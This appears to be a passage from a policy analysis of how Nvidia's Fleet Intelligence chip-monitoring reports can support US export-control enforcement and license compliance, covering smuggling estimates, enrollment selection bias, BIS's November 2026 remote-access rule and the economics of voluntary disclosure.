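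The 100,000 monitored chips are 1.4% of 7 million. But Nvidia gave the 100,000 figure in November 2026, after another year of sales. If it had kept selling about 1 million chips a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2025, the total would now be about 11 million and the monitored share would be 0.9%. Sales have probably grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter by all makers has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, although part of that growth comes from chips becoming more powerful.

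These totals are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two, and that it counts all chips delivered, including any that were never switched on or have since been retired. These uncertainties don't change the answer much, because with around 1% of chips monitored, the diverted share of the total could be anything from 0 to 99% even if every monitored chip were in the right place.

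To get a narrower range, an analyst has to bring in other evidence or make assumptions, and researchers who estimate smuggling do both. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. This implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Fleet Intelligence happens to monitor about the same number of chips now.

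In the most recent full estimate, Epoch AI puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at 466,000, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to about 1.09 million. The median equals 660,000 H100s in computing power because many of the chips were newer, faster models. Epoch AI compares this with a CNAS estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone and an estimate of 378,000 through 2025 by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology. The intervals overlap heavily, but the estimates are not fully independent because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

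Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents reported missing or diverted in indictments and news reports, then adjusted that total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively, which are reasonably close given how different the evidence is.

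The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median assumption is about 25%, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range from 10% to 80%. Epoch AI says the evidence does not allow a confident choice within that range. The result is therefore an informed judgment about the size of the problem. It is still much more informative than a range of 0 to 99%, and it relies on court cases and market reporting, not on Nvidia's monitoring.

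On these figures, roughly one in twenty of the AI chips that Nvidia has sold since 2022 ended up in China illegally. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is about twice the number of chips that Fleet Intelligence monitors. All the smuggled chips could easily be among those that don't report, so a monitoring record that shows no smuggling is consistent with several hundred thousand smuggled chips.

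World coverage is also the wrong figure for most enforcement work. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, and estimates that five large American technology companies account for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips from 2023 to 2025. Adding all of those companies' chips to Fleet Intelligence would greatly raise world coverage but give BIS almost no information about chips in Malaysia.

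Better coverage could matter in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs agencies can also disagree because they classify goods or record their origin differently. The reports could cover a useful part of Malaysia's chips if 80,000 of the monitored GPUs are there, but not if only 800 are. Nvidia has the breakdown and could give it to BIS. For comparison, Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more chips than the 100,000 that Nvidia cites for the whole world.

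### Why the enrolled operators are a poor sample

Low coverage would matter less if the monitored chips were a random sample. If 5% of all Nvidia chips had been diverted and Nvidia had picked 100,000 at random to monitor, about 5,000 of them would be in the wrong place. Finding no misplaced chips would then be very strong evidence that the smuggling estimates were wrong.

Operators decide whether to enroll, and those that divert chips have different reasons for enrolling or not than those that don't. This causes a selection effect, the error that arises when those who choose to report differ from those who do not.

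An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose 60 of 2,000 equal-sized operators (3%) divert chips, and monitoring is optional. If 20% of the 1,940 honest operators (388) and 5% of the diverters (3) enroll, then 0.77% of the 391 enrolled operators divert chips.

The 2,000 operators include 60 diverters. Suppose an analyst investigates all 391 operators that report and correctly identifies the 3 diverters among them. Applying that rate, 0.77%, to all 2,000 operators would give an estimate of only about 15 diverters. A random sample of 391 operators would have contained about 12, which would have given an estimate close to 60.

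More data of the same kind would not help. If enrollment doubled in both groups, the service would have 776 honest operators and 6 diverters. The share would still be 0.77%, and the analyst would have a smaller margin of error around the same wrong number. Comparing similar operators, such as those in the same country or of the same size, helps only if the diverters among them enroll as readily as the honest operators. The analyst can't check this, because the difference in enrollment comes from an intention that diverters hide.

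To correct the figure, the analyst would need to know how much less willing diverters are to enroll than honest operators. Among the enrolled, there are 3 diverters to 388 honest operators. Dividing those odds by the ratio of the diverters' enrollment rate to the honest operators' rate gives the true odds. In the illustration, diverters enroll at a quarter of the honest rate, so the true odds are 12 to 388, which means 3% of all operators are diverters. The analyst can't infer the ratio from the 391 enrolled operators, because other ratios fit the same data equally well.

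| How readily diverters enroll, compared with honest operators | True share of diverters that would produce 3 in 391 |
|---|---|
| Twice as readily | 0.4% |
| Equally | 0.8% |
| A quarter as readily | 3% |
| A tenth as readily | 7% |
| A twentieth as readily | 13% |

The top row could become realistic, even though monitoring should deter smugglers, because partner status in Southeast Asia now reportedly depends on enrollment. A company that plans to resell chips in China needs a steady supply, so it might want partner status more than an honest rival that already has enough chips. The direction of the error can therefore change with the terms of enrollment, and an analyst should not pool operators who joined to get a dashboard with those who joined to secure a supply of chips.

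The illustration's assumption that the analyst can spot the three enrolled diverters is optimistic, because a diverter that enrolls will try to make its reports look normal. If all three succeed, the analyst finds no diverters among 391 operators, and no correction of this kind can turn zero into 60. The analyst must separately decide what to conclude about an operator that stays out, which depends on how many honest operators also stay out.

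### Partial enrollment inside one company

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a company enrolls only some of its servers. According to NVIDIA, the dashboard can show the whole enrolled fleet or a single compute zone. Neither view includes servers the company never enrolled, so a site can look complete even when many of the company's servers are missing.

The simplest way to exploit this is to enroll only the clean site. A company with two data centers can enroll every server in one and invite inspectors to visit. It can also hold its other chips through an affiliate with a different name. An officer who asks for coverage at "the Johor facility" will get a truthful answer of 100%. The officer should ask about every chip that the company and its affiliates have bought, wherever the chips are.

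A company can also enroll only its new chips, often for innocent reasons. Setting up the agent on new servers is easy, while adding it to old ones takes work and may disturb customers. A100s cannot be enrolled at all. But chips that arrived before monitoring began have the longest unobserved history, and many smuggled chips are older models. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the Hopper generation, and that Blackwell chips made up only about half of the 2025 total. A report that covers a company's Blackwells but not its Hoppers could miss most of the period when diversion might have happened.

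The company with 10,000 chips might look like this once the officer asks for a breakdown:

| Chips | Bought | Reporting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, main site | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| Hopper, main site | 3,000 | 2,900 | 97% |
| Hopper, second site | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Whole company | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |

The overall reporting rate of 80% is correct, but it doesn't show that almost none of the chips at a second site are reporting. The 100 chips not reporting at the main site could easily be spares. The 1,900 at the second site need a better explanation, and the company may well have one, such as a government customer that does not allow outside connections.

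Some companies may enroll to gain trust. Honest companies have good reason to want credit for being open, as Rudometkin's remarks to Martin suggest. CSIS recommends giving companies that accept voluntary verification easier access to American technology. This reward would raise coverage, but it would also give a diverter a reason to enroll a first batch of 500 chips, report on them faithfully for a year, and then use that record to apply for 20,000.

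The clean year is evidence, but it covers only the 500 chips, at a time when the company had little to gain by diverting them. Alleged smuggling schemes have started small and grown. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the scheme expanded over time and moved to Blackwell chips once they became available. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling also includes a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. Sophisticated buyers expect such checks and have reason to prepare for them. An officer who gives credit for a good record can guard against this by requiring the 20,000 new chips to report as well, so that the officer doesn't have to rely on the old record to judge them.

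### What the reports are good for

Reports are most useful when the question is about particular chips. Suppose an informant sends BIS a photograph of a server for sale in Shenzhen, and its legible serial number matches the Johor license. If that server's chips pass a fresh attestation the same afternoon, and a landmark in Singapore times their replies at 5 milliseconds, they are within 500 km of Singapore. Either the label in the photograph is a copy, or the seller is advertising a server it does not have. The officer can drop the allegation about that server without sending anyone to Johor. This conclusion covers only that server's chips, so it does not depend on how the company chose which chips to enroll.

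The reports can also reveal equipment moves that companies are not trying to hide. An operator might move 200 servers to a new building in Jakarta without checking whether its license allows this, and leave the agent running. A change in the servers' public internet address, or a quick reply to a landmark in Jakarta, would show the move. A head office could also learn this way that a local manager had sent equipment somewhere it was not supposed to go.

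A buyer who enrolls chips in good faith can expose a seller who diverted them. If a company in Bangkok buys used servers from a broker and enrolls them, the serial numbers may turn out to belong to the Johor license. The Bangkok company may not have known, but the officer would now know that the chips left Johor, that a broker handled them, and that the company in Johor still lists them as its own. Foreign resellers are subject to US export rules too, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, but BIS may struggle to get their records. The buyer's invoice would show BIS part of the trail that it could not otherwise see. Chips that report without appearing on a company's purchase list therefore deserve as much attention as chips that have stopped reporting.

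A diverter that knows about the software will avoid these mistakes, so the reports catch mostly careless people and people someone else has deceived. It is hard to say how much smuggling that covers. Evidence from China does not depend on what operators choose to reveal. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes. If records like these gave serial numbers or named a supplier, an officer could compare them with the purchase list and the reporting list to see which company last had the chips.

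The biggest practical benefit may be a shorter search, because BIS has a small budget and few inspectors, and visiting data centers takes a lot of staff time. If reports from 8,000 of a company's 10,000 chips give good evidence of their location, inspectors can spend their visit on the other 2,000. Serial numbers would help investigators trace specific chips. The press figures for Megaspeed show that about 50,000 chips were missing from Nvidia's catalog, but not which ones. With their serial numbers, investigators could ask each supplier when it shipped them and to what address, and could check whether any had since come in for repair or started reporting under another company's name.

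## Using monitoring records to show compliance with a license

A company with an export license for AI chips must be able to show that the chips went where the license allows and that no prohibited party is using them. Monitoring records can help a good deal in showing where the chips are but very little in showing who uses them, and the rule BIS issued in November 2026 is largely about users. Even extensive Fleet Intelligence reports may therefore document compliance with only the location requirements, which are the easier half of the license.

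### What the rules ask for

An ordinary license names the parties, the chips and the quantity, and BIS can attach conditions. Companies must keep their export records for five years.

The Data Center Validated End User program requires much more. BIS created it in October 2024 so that approved data centers could receive chips without a separate license for each sale. Under the rule published in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant must list its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it, and describe how much computing power each intended use needs. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and its government must give assurances to the United States. An approved company may move chips within the country only to another of its own approved locations. The "logging and monitoring plan" in the application is part of the company's information-security plan and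 does not involve tracking where the chips are.

Approved data centers report to BIS every six months on their current inventory of items received, the date each arrived, who received it, and how the data center is using its computing power (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A Fleet Intelligence inventory could supply serial numbers and a check on the count, but not arrival dates, because a server may enroll weeks after delivery. BIS could also ask for location reports, since *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, which lists what applicants must submit, lets BIS request additional information during its review.

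The program's current form is uncertain. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided it into two. "Universal" validated end users, from the United States and certain allied countries, could build data centers in most of the world under one authorization, while "national" ones could build only in specified places. BIS has since rescinded the rule, but CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026, still contained guidelines for both kinds. The guidelines call for a track record of complying with export law or a credible plan to comply. An applicant should ask BIS which version applies now. If the guidelines remain in force, a few years of complete monitoring reports would be useful evidence of a track record.

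BIS used to presume that it would deny licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips, if the exporter certifies a long list of facts. For each product, the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers and secures its building, and list any intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. An independent American laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves, but need only test a sample.

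The H200 terms don't require reports of location or telemetry, but BIS plans to check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate." Location reports would add little because the license allows the chips to be in China. The main risk is that they reach a military user in the same city as the approved buyer, and a timed reply to a server in Shanghai could not distinguish between the two buildings. Fleet Intelligence also provides no signed evidence of an H200's identity, because the H200 is a Hopper chip.

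### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, while BIS collects comments. It requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception, subject to reporting requirements, for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. An American neocloud's data center in Johor could therefore receive chips without a license, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement seems not to cover that data center either.

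The rule also restricts whom a data center may serve, wherever the data center is. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 is BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Data centers and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly.

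Selling chips to such companies anywhere outside the United States already required a license, as BIS confirmed in guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). The rules on renting have changed. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. For 17 years, then, export law gave cloud companies little reason to find out who owned their customers' parent companies. Many will now have to ask customers they have served for years about their ownership.

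A license requirement can also arise long after the chips arrive. If a data center starts supplying a significant volume to a Chinese-owned customer, its owner or operator may need a license even if it had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." An application filed in mid-February will probably be too late, because the license must be granted by the deadline. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online store shows a shopper.

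The rule's summary and the opening of its background section do not mention location verification or telemetry. They use the word "monitoring" only in a warning that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The BIS (2026) press release does not mention location checks either. But BIS can require reports as a condition of a particular license, so a licensee should read its own conditions and the text of the new section 744.24 before treating monitoring as optional.

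### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, can perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP per chip

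12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

A customer therefore crosses the threshold at 334 B200s, or 42 servers with eight chips each. The threshold is about 760 chips for a slower chip like the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800. A neocloud with 5,000 B200s could cross the threshold by renting 7% of them to a single Chinese-owned customer.

TPP measures capacity at a given moment, but many billing systems count chip-hours. A customer that rents 400 B200s for one week has access to 14.4 million TPP. A customer that rents 40 for ten weeks pays for the same number of chip-hours but never has access to more than 1.44 million TPP. The company therefore has to record the largest number of chips each customer could use at once.

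The total also has to combine the TPP of different chip models. A customer with 300 B200s is under the threshold at 10.8 million TPP, but adding 80 H200s would bring the total to about 12.1 million.

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A customer with 200 B200s in Johor and 200 in Kuala Lumpur has 7.2 million TPP at each site, which is allowed, but 14.4 million if the sites are linked. It is less clear how to count several customers, because Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Until BIS settles the point, the cautious approach is to add up the computing power of all the Chinese-owned customers. Companies can ask BIS to clarify this in comments on the rule,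 which are due by January 19, 2027.

### Building the file

The compliance officer should start with a list of every chip the license covers. Each row needs the serial number, the model and its TPP, the license number, the approved site, the seller's invoice, the arrival date and the name of the person who received it. Recording these details when the chips arrive is much easier than gathering them a year later. Once a chip has passed an attestation, the officer can add its device identifier.

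The company should then enroll every chip that Fleet Intelligence supports, using site labels that match the addresses on the license. It should leave the inventory and attestation reports on and file a copy of the agent's settings. A customer that rents a whole server from a cloud company often controls the server's operating system and could remove the agent, so the rental contract should require the customer to leave it running.

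Some chips will not report, and the officer should explain each of them in writing before anyone asks. The file for the Johor company with 10,000 chips might account for them like this:

| Chips | Number | Evidence in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwells that report | 5,000 | Attestation results and inventory reports |
| Hoppers that report | 3,000 | Inventory reports, plus an auditor's check of a sample |
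| Hoppers kept as spares | 60 | Receiving records and an auditor's count |
| Hoppers out for repair | 40 | Return papers and replacement serial numbers |
| Hoppers at a site whose customer forbids outside connections | 1,900 | The customer's letter and an auditor's visit |

Each explanation needs a review date, because a reason like "awaiting installation" that is good a week after a chip arrives is poor a year later. During the visit, the auditor can run Nvidia's separate attestation toolkit on a sample of the Hopper chips, which gives stronger evidence than Fleet Intelligence does.

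The company should export the inventory on the same day every month, have Nvidia sign it, and keep it for five years with the full attestation results and the removal log. An analyst in 2029 may want to know where the chips were in March 2027, and the company should not rely on Nvidia's portal to show that. A fixed date also prevents the company from waiting to export the inventory until everything is in place.

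Staff should log outages and moves on the day they happen. Each entry should give the serial numbers, the times, the reason and the name of the person responsible, along with evidence such as a repair ticket or a notice from the power company. Staff should check the license before moving a server, since it may name only one site. The log should also record new customers and changes in customers' ownership, because under the November rule either can create a license requirement even if no server moves.

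An outside auditor should then check the records in the file against each other. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could trace a random sample of chips through the license, invoice, shipping documents and warehouse receiving report, checking that the parties, quantities and destinations match. They rate this method's effectiveness as low on its own because people can forge documents. It would work better alongside attestation, since a forger would also need the chip. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors, so the company should ask its licensing officer in advance whether BIS will give weight to a particular firm's findings.

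Before the company sends its first report, the parties should agree in writing on who may see it. The inventory shows where expensive equipment is, and customers may not want anyone to know how much computing power they rent. BIS and the auditor need to know who the customers are and who owns them to apply the November rule. Nvidia does not need this information to run the monitoring service, although it reportedly asks neoclouds for customer lists when it allocates chips. The agreement should also allow Nvidia to send machine records directly to BIS, and a local lawyer should check that Malaysian law and the customers' contracts permit these disclosures.

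A company that collects these records also has to read them. The November rule depends on what a party knows, and Avellar and Grunewald explain that under BIS's guidance, exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. If the records show that 400 servers went offline in one night, and nobody at the company asked why, they could become evidence against the company.

### Who the remote customers are

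Suppose the Johor company has done all of this, and BIS asks whether it complies with the November rule. One of its customers, a company registered in Singapore, rents 400 B200s totaling 14.4 million TPP. If the customer's ultimate parent is Singaporean, the rental does not need a license under the restriction on whom data centers may serve. If the parent is in Shenzhen, it does, unless an exception applies. The chips would produce the same monitoring records in both cases.

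The Johor company has to collect details of the customer's ownership structure, shareholders, directors and actual owners, and check them against corporate registries to find the parent. Avellar and Grunewald suggest similar checks for chip buyers. Payments from an unrelated company and logins from China would be useful clues, but neither would establish who owns the customer. An engineer in Shenzhen may work for a Singaporean-owned company, and a Chinese-owned company can have all its engineers in Singapore.

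The Singapore company might also sublet the chips. The rule covers indirect access, so the rental contract should require customers to disclose anyone else they let use the chips. A customer that hides its owners may lie about this too, but the Johor company can check whether the declaration fits the customer's business. For example, a ten-person firm that rents 400 B200s around the clock should be able to explain what it does with them.

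The monitoring records are more useful for working out how much computing power each customer gets. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers calculate this from their allocation logs and billing records, then report it to BIS or an accredited auditor. The auditor could check the figures against the telemetry. This method gives total computing over a period, so the auditor would also need the peak number of chips to apply BIS's threshold. A buyer could still stay under the threshold by renting 200 B200s from each of several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information to catch this, as banks do to detect fraud.

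| License question | Do monitoring records answer it? | What else the file needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the licensed chips arrive? | Partly; they cover only enrolled chips | Invoices, receiving records and a physical count |
| Are they still at the approved site? | Partly; well for Blackwells with a timed location check from a useful landmark | An auditor's visit, especially for the Hoppers |
| Does a Chinese-owned customer have more than 12 million TPP? | Partly; they show which chips are running | Allocation logs and the customer's peak number of chips |
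| Are two sites linked? | Barely; heavy traffic between them is a clue | Network diagrams and contracts |
| Who ultimately owns the customer? | No | Registry filings and shareholder lists |
| Does the customer supply anyone else? | No | Contract terms, declarations and an audit |
| Is the work an exempt recommender system? | No | The customer's declaration and a check of its business |

The February deadline also makes records of past customers important. Fleet Intelligence became generally available only in May 2026, so a company will have to rely on contracts and bills for earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. A company with a history of large Chinese-owned customers should therefore have a lawyer review how its application describes that history.

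### Reports from the operator, Nvidia or an auditor

The weight that monitoring data deserves depends partly on who gives it to the licensing officer. Suppose the Johor company removes 50 servers from the service on February 10, enrolls them again on February 27, and exports a signed inventory report on March 1. The report keeps the original enrollment dates, so the officer has no reason to ask about the 17-day gap.

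If Nvidia sent its records directly to BIS, the officer would be much more likely to notice the gap. Nvidia could include the removal log and reports from other dates, and the company could not choose what to leave out. But these records would still contain the site labels that the company typed in and omit every chip it had never enrolled. Nvidia's announcement describes customers using the tool to verify their products for BIS audits, which suggests that the customer would normally hand over the report.

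By comparing the purchase list with what is in the building, an auditor could discover chips that the company had bought but not enrolled in the monitoring service. The auditor can also read the rental contracts, which neither Nvidia's records nor the inventory report contains. For questions about customers, a competent audit is better evidence than any amount of telemetry. But it covers only the days of the visit and the records the auditor sees. The company also usually pays for the audit, so an auditor who wants repeat business may be reluctant to challenge the company.

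These sources work best together. In the Johor example, Nvidia's log would show the 17-day gap, and the auditor could then ask to see the repair tickets or shipping papers for those 50 servers. If the auditor only confirms that the company's report matches Nvidia's portal, the officer should give that little extra weight, because the report and the portal come from the same data.

### Nvidia as seller and witness

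Nvidia designs the chips, sells many of them, and decides which customers get them when supply is short. It also runs the attestation service, stores the records, and signs the reports. BIS would therefore be relying on reports from a company that earns money when its customers get licenses.

BIS did not accept this arrangement for the H200. The laboratory that tests the chips chooses the sample. It must have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, and may earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. Nvidia could not meet that standard for its own products. The same reason for wanting an independent check applies to Fleet Intelligence, although a laboratory measures a chip's speed once, while Fleet Intelligence needs continuing access to machines that Nvidia understands better than anyone else.

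Nvidia has no obvious reason to falsify an attestation, and being caught would damage it enormously. The more realistic risk is that it may not look for evidence of diversion or may not pass on what it finds. Nvidia is responsible for a reseller's diversion only if it knows about it, so evidence in its own database would create a legal problem and lose it a customer. That gives it a reason not to search the data closely, even though BIS's guidance forbids willful ignorance. Martin reports that the government is also scrutinizing Nvidia's export compliance, and the company benefits from any record that makes its customers look compliant.

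Officials might have learned more about Megaspeed from an independent auditor. Huang told the Senate about the clean inspections there, but an auditor reporting them would have been expected to mention the chips missing from Nvidia's catalog too.

Nvidia risks losing sales if it reports that a large customer's chips have turned up in the wrong country, so an export-control officer can take such a report seriously. A report of no problems deserves more checking, because Nvidia benefits from continuing to sell to that customer. Reports of violations would also need more checking if Nvidia had a reason to want the customer in trouble, for example because the customer had begun buying a competitor's chips.

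BIS could rely less on Nvidia without replacing the software. It could require the raw signed evidence as well as the "Verified" status, so an auditor could check the signatures independently. The auditor would still rely on Nvidia's certificates to know which keys belong to genuine chips. Someone other than Nvidia could run the landmark servers used to check location. BIS could also ask for a record of every removal and failed attestation at licensed sites, so Nvidia would not have to decide which ones looked suspicious.

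### Adopting the software to win approval

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts offered to adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped win approval for exports to Malaysia. He also told Martin that honest customers there now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance" after passing screening and background checks. Offering to install free software is an obvious step for a seller in that position.

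A licensing officer can learn very little about an applicant from its offer to monitor its chips, because a company planning to divert them could easily make the same offer on the day it applied. The offer isn't grounds for suspicion either, since companies do many useful things because a regulator rewards them, and most that make such an offer will be honest. An operator that enrolled its whole fleet in monitoring a year before it needed a license has given somewhat better evidence, because it had less to gain at the time.

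A Blackwell chip's signature is equally hard to forge whether the operator enrolled the chip to please BIS or to watch for overheating. But a company can make its reports look better by manually altering or leaving out information in other entries, such as the site label, the list of enrolled servers and the explanations for missing servers. An officer who knows that a license depended on the reports should spend more time checking these entries.

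Rudometkin's offer also raises a practical problem. International Computer Concepts sells to customers in the region, and it may have no control over the servers once it has delivered them. If it promises BIS that the chips will report and the buyer later removes the agent, it has broken a promise it could not keep by itself. The license should therefore bind the operator as well as the seller, list the serial numbers, and state how soon each chip must start reporting and whom the operator must tell if it stops.

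## When failure to take part is evidence of diversion

International Computer Concepts was willing to install Fleet Intelligence. If a neocloud in Penang with several thousand Blackwell chips refused, a licensing officer might wonder what it had to hide, since the software is free and clean reports would help with the company's next license application.

In 1981 two economists showed that this suspicion is fully justified if honest companies can prove their honesty at no cost, because then only companies with bad news have a reason to stay silent. But operators of AI chips face costs and obstacles that the economists' theory left out. At today's enrollment rates, an operator's absence from Fleet Intelligence is very weak evidence of diversion.

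### Why silence should give the guilty away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If the seller keeps quiet, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have charged more by promising at least three. Similarly, buyers should take a promise of "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

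Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer assumes that any withheld data is very unfavorable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Milgrom noted that a regulated company trying to influence its regulator is in much the same position as the salesman.

To apply this to chips, suppose there are three equally common kinds of operator. Clean operators have every chip at its licensed location. Careless operators have moved some servers without permission. Diverters have sold chips to China. An officer who knew all the facts would rate them 100, 70 and 10 respectively, and operators with higher ratings get licenses faster.

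If nobody reports, the officer can't tell the operators apart and gives them all the average rating, 60. Clean operators can raise their rating to 100 by reporting, so they report. That leaves only the careless operators and the diverters silent, with an average rating of 40. Careless operators can get 70 by reporting, even though their reports show some violations, so they report too. Only the diverters are still silent, and the officer can rate every silent operator 10. Economists call this unraveling, because the silent group loses its best remaining members at each step.

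The result depends on several assumptions:

- Reports are truthful. An operator that can send a convincing false report has no need to stay silent.
- Reporting costs the operator nothing.
- Every operator is able to report, and the officer knows this.
- The officer can tell when a report is incomplete. Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
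- Operators expect the officer to think the worst of those who stay silent, and they care about the officer's opinion.

Fleet Intelligence doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions. The operator can type in the site label, and an officer without a purchase list can't tell whether a report is complete. Economists have studied what happens when reporting has a cost and when some parties have nothing to report. Both problems are common among AI chip operators.

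### When reporting is costly

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure to the theory. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of lecture notes from Stanford University, gives the condition that determines who stays silent:

*T* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*]

Here *x* is the rating an operator would get if the officer knew everything, and *c* is the burden of reporting, measured in rating points. *T* is the threshold rating at which an operator does equally well by reporting or staying silent. The right-hand side is the average *x* of operators below the threshold, which is the rating a silent operator gets.

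If operators' true ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average rating below the threshold is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. When the burden of reporting, *c*, is 10 points, operators with ratings below 20 stay silent. When it is 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent, including many companies that have done little wrong. If it is 50 points or more, nobody reports, and the officer learns nothing from silence.

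A company that could send signed evidence and a timed location check but chooses not to should attract more suspicion than one that could have sent only a site label it typed in itself. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes later work by Verrecchia, which found that the disclosure threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms a company more.

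This model assumes the same cost for every operator, but the costs of monitoring AI chips vary a lot. Suppose the cost is 30 points for most operators, so silent ones get a rating of 30. A clean operator that deserves 100 might lose the contract with its largest customer, a defense ministry, if it installed the software. If that loss is worth 75 points, reporting would leave the operator with 25, so it stays silent and accepts the 30.

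### When some operators cannot report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not affect their company's future earnings. According to Smith, one explanation is that some managers have no information and cannot credibly prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and appear to have no news.

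An example with the three kinds of operator shows how much a diverter can gain from this. Suppose there are 100 operators of each kind, and 30 of each cannot report because of their hardware or network. Every clean or careless operator that can report does so. The silent group then consists of 100 diverters, 30 clean operators and 30 careless ones, with an average rating of 38. Each diverter's rating has risen from 10 to 38 only because some other operators could not report.

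An export official has an advantage over the investors in Dye's model because an operator that cannot report can often prove it. Invoices show which chips the operator bought, and an inspector can check whether a building has an outside connection. If the official could identify all 90 operators that cannot report, the remaining 70 silent operators would all be diverters. It is therefore worth finding out which operators could have reported before drawing any conclusion about those that didn't.

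An operator's response to outside news can also reveal that it had records it claimed not to have. Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* considers managers who stay quiet until investors learn bad news independently, then publish information showing that things are better than investors feared. Investors can conclude that those managers had the information all along. Suppose the Penang neocloud says for a year that it can't produce location records. A newspaper then alleges that 2,000 of its chips are missing, and within days the company produces a year of records showing that only 200 are. The officer now knows about the 200 missing chips and that the company's excuse was false.

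These models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Smith cites research showing that the models can't explain how often managers voluntarily publish bad news. Some managers may do so because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for honesty, and an operator may report its own mistakes to BIS for similar reasons.

### Innocent reasons for staying out

Some operators have only A100s, which the service doesn't support. Others have only Hoppers and might reasonably decide that reports without signed evidence aren't worth the trouble.

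Some data centers keep their machines off the internet, and their security staff may be unwilling to change that policy for a dashboard.

Some operators could easily report but don't take part because their customers require confidentiality. A bank or government agency may forbid its cloud provider to send a third party any data about the machines it uses. Some countries' laws may also restrict sending such data abroad, especially when the customer is a public body.

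Foreign operators may also distrust a monitoring service run by an American company. In the summer of 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration said it was investigating whether Nvidia's H20 chips had features that could track or disable them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reports that Nvidia responded days later by denying that its chips had backdoors and warning that hackers could exploit such features. Nvidia also argued that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

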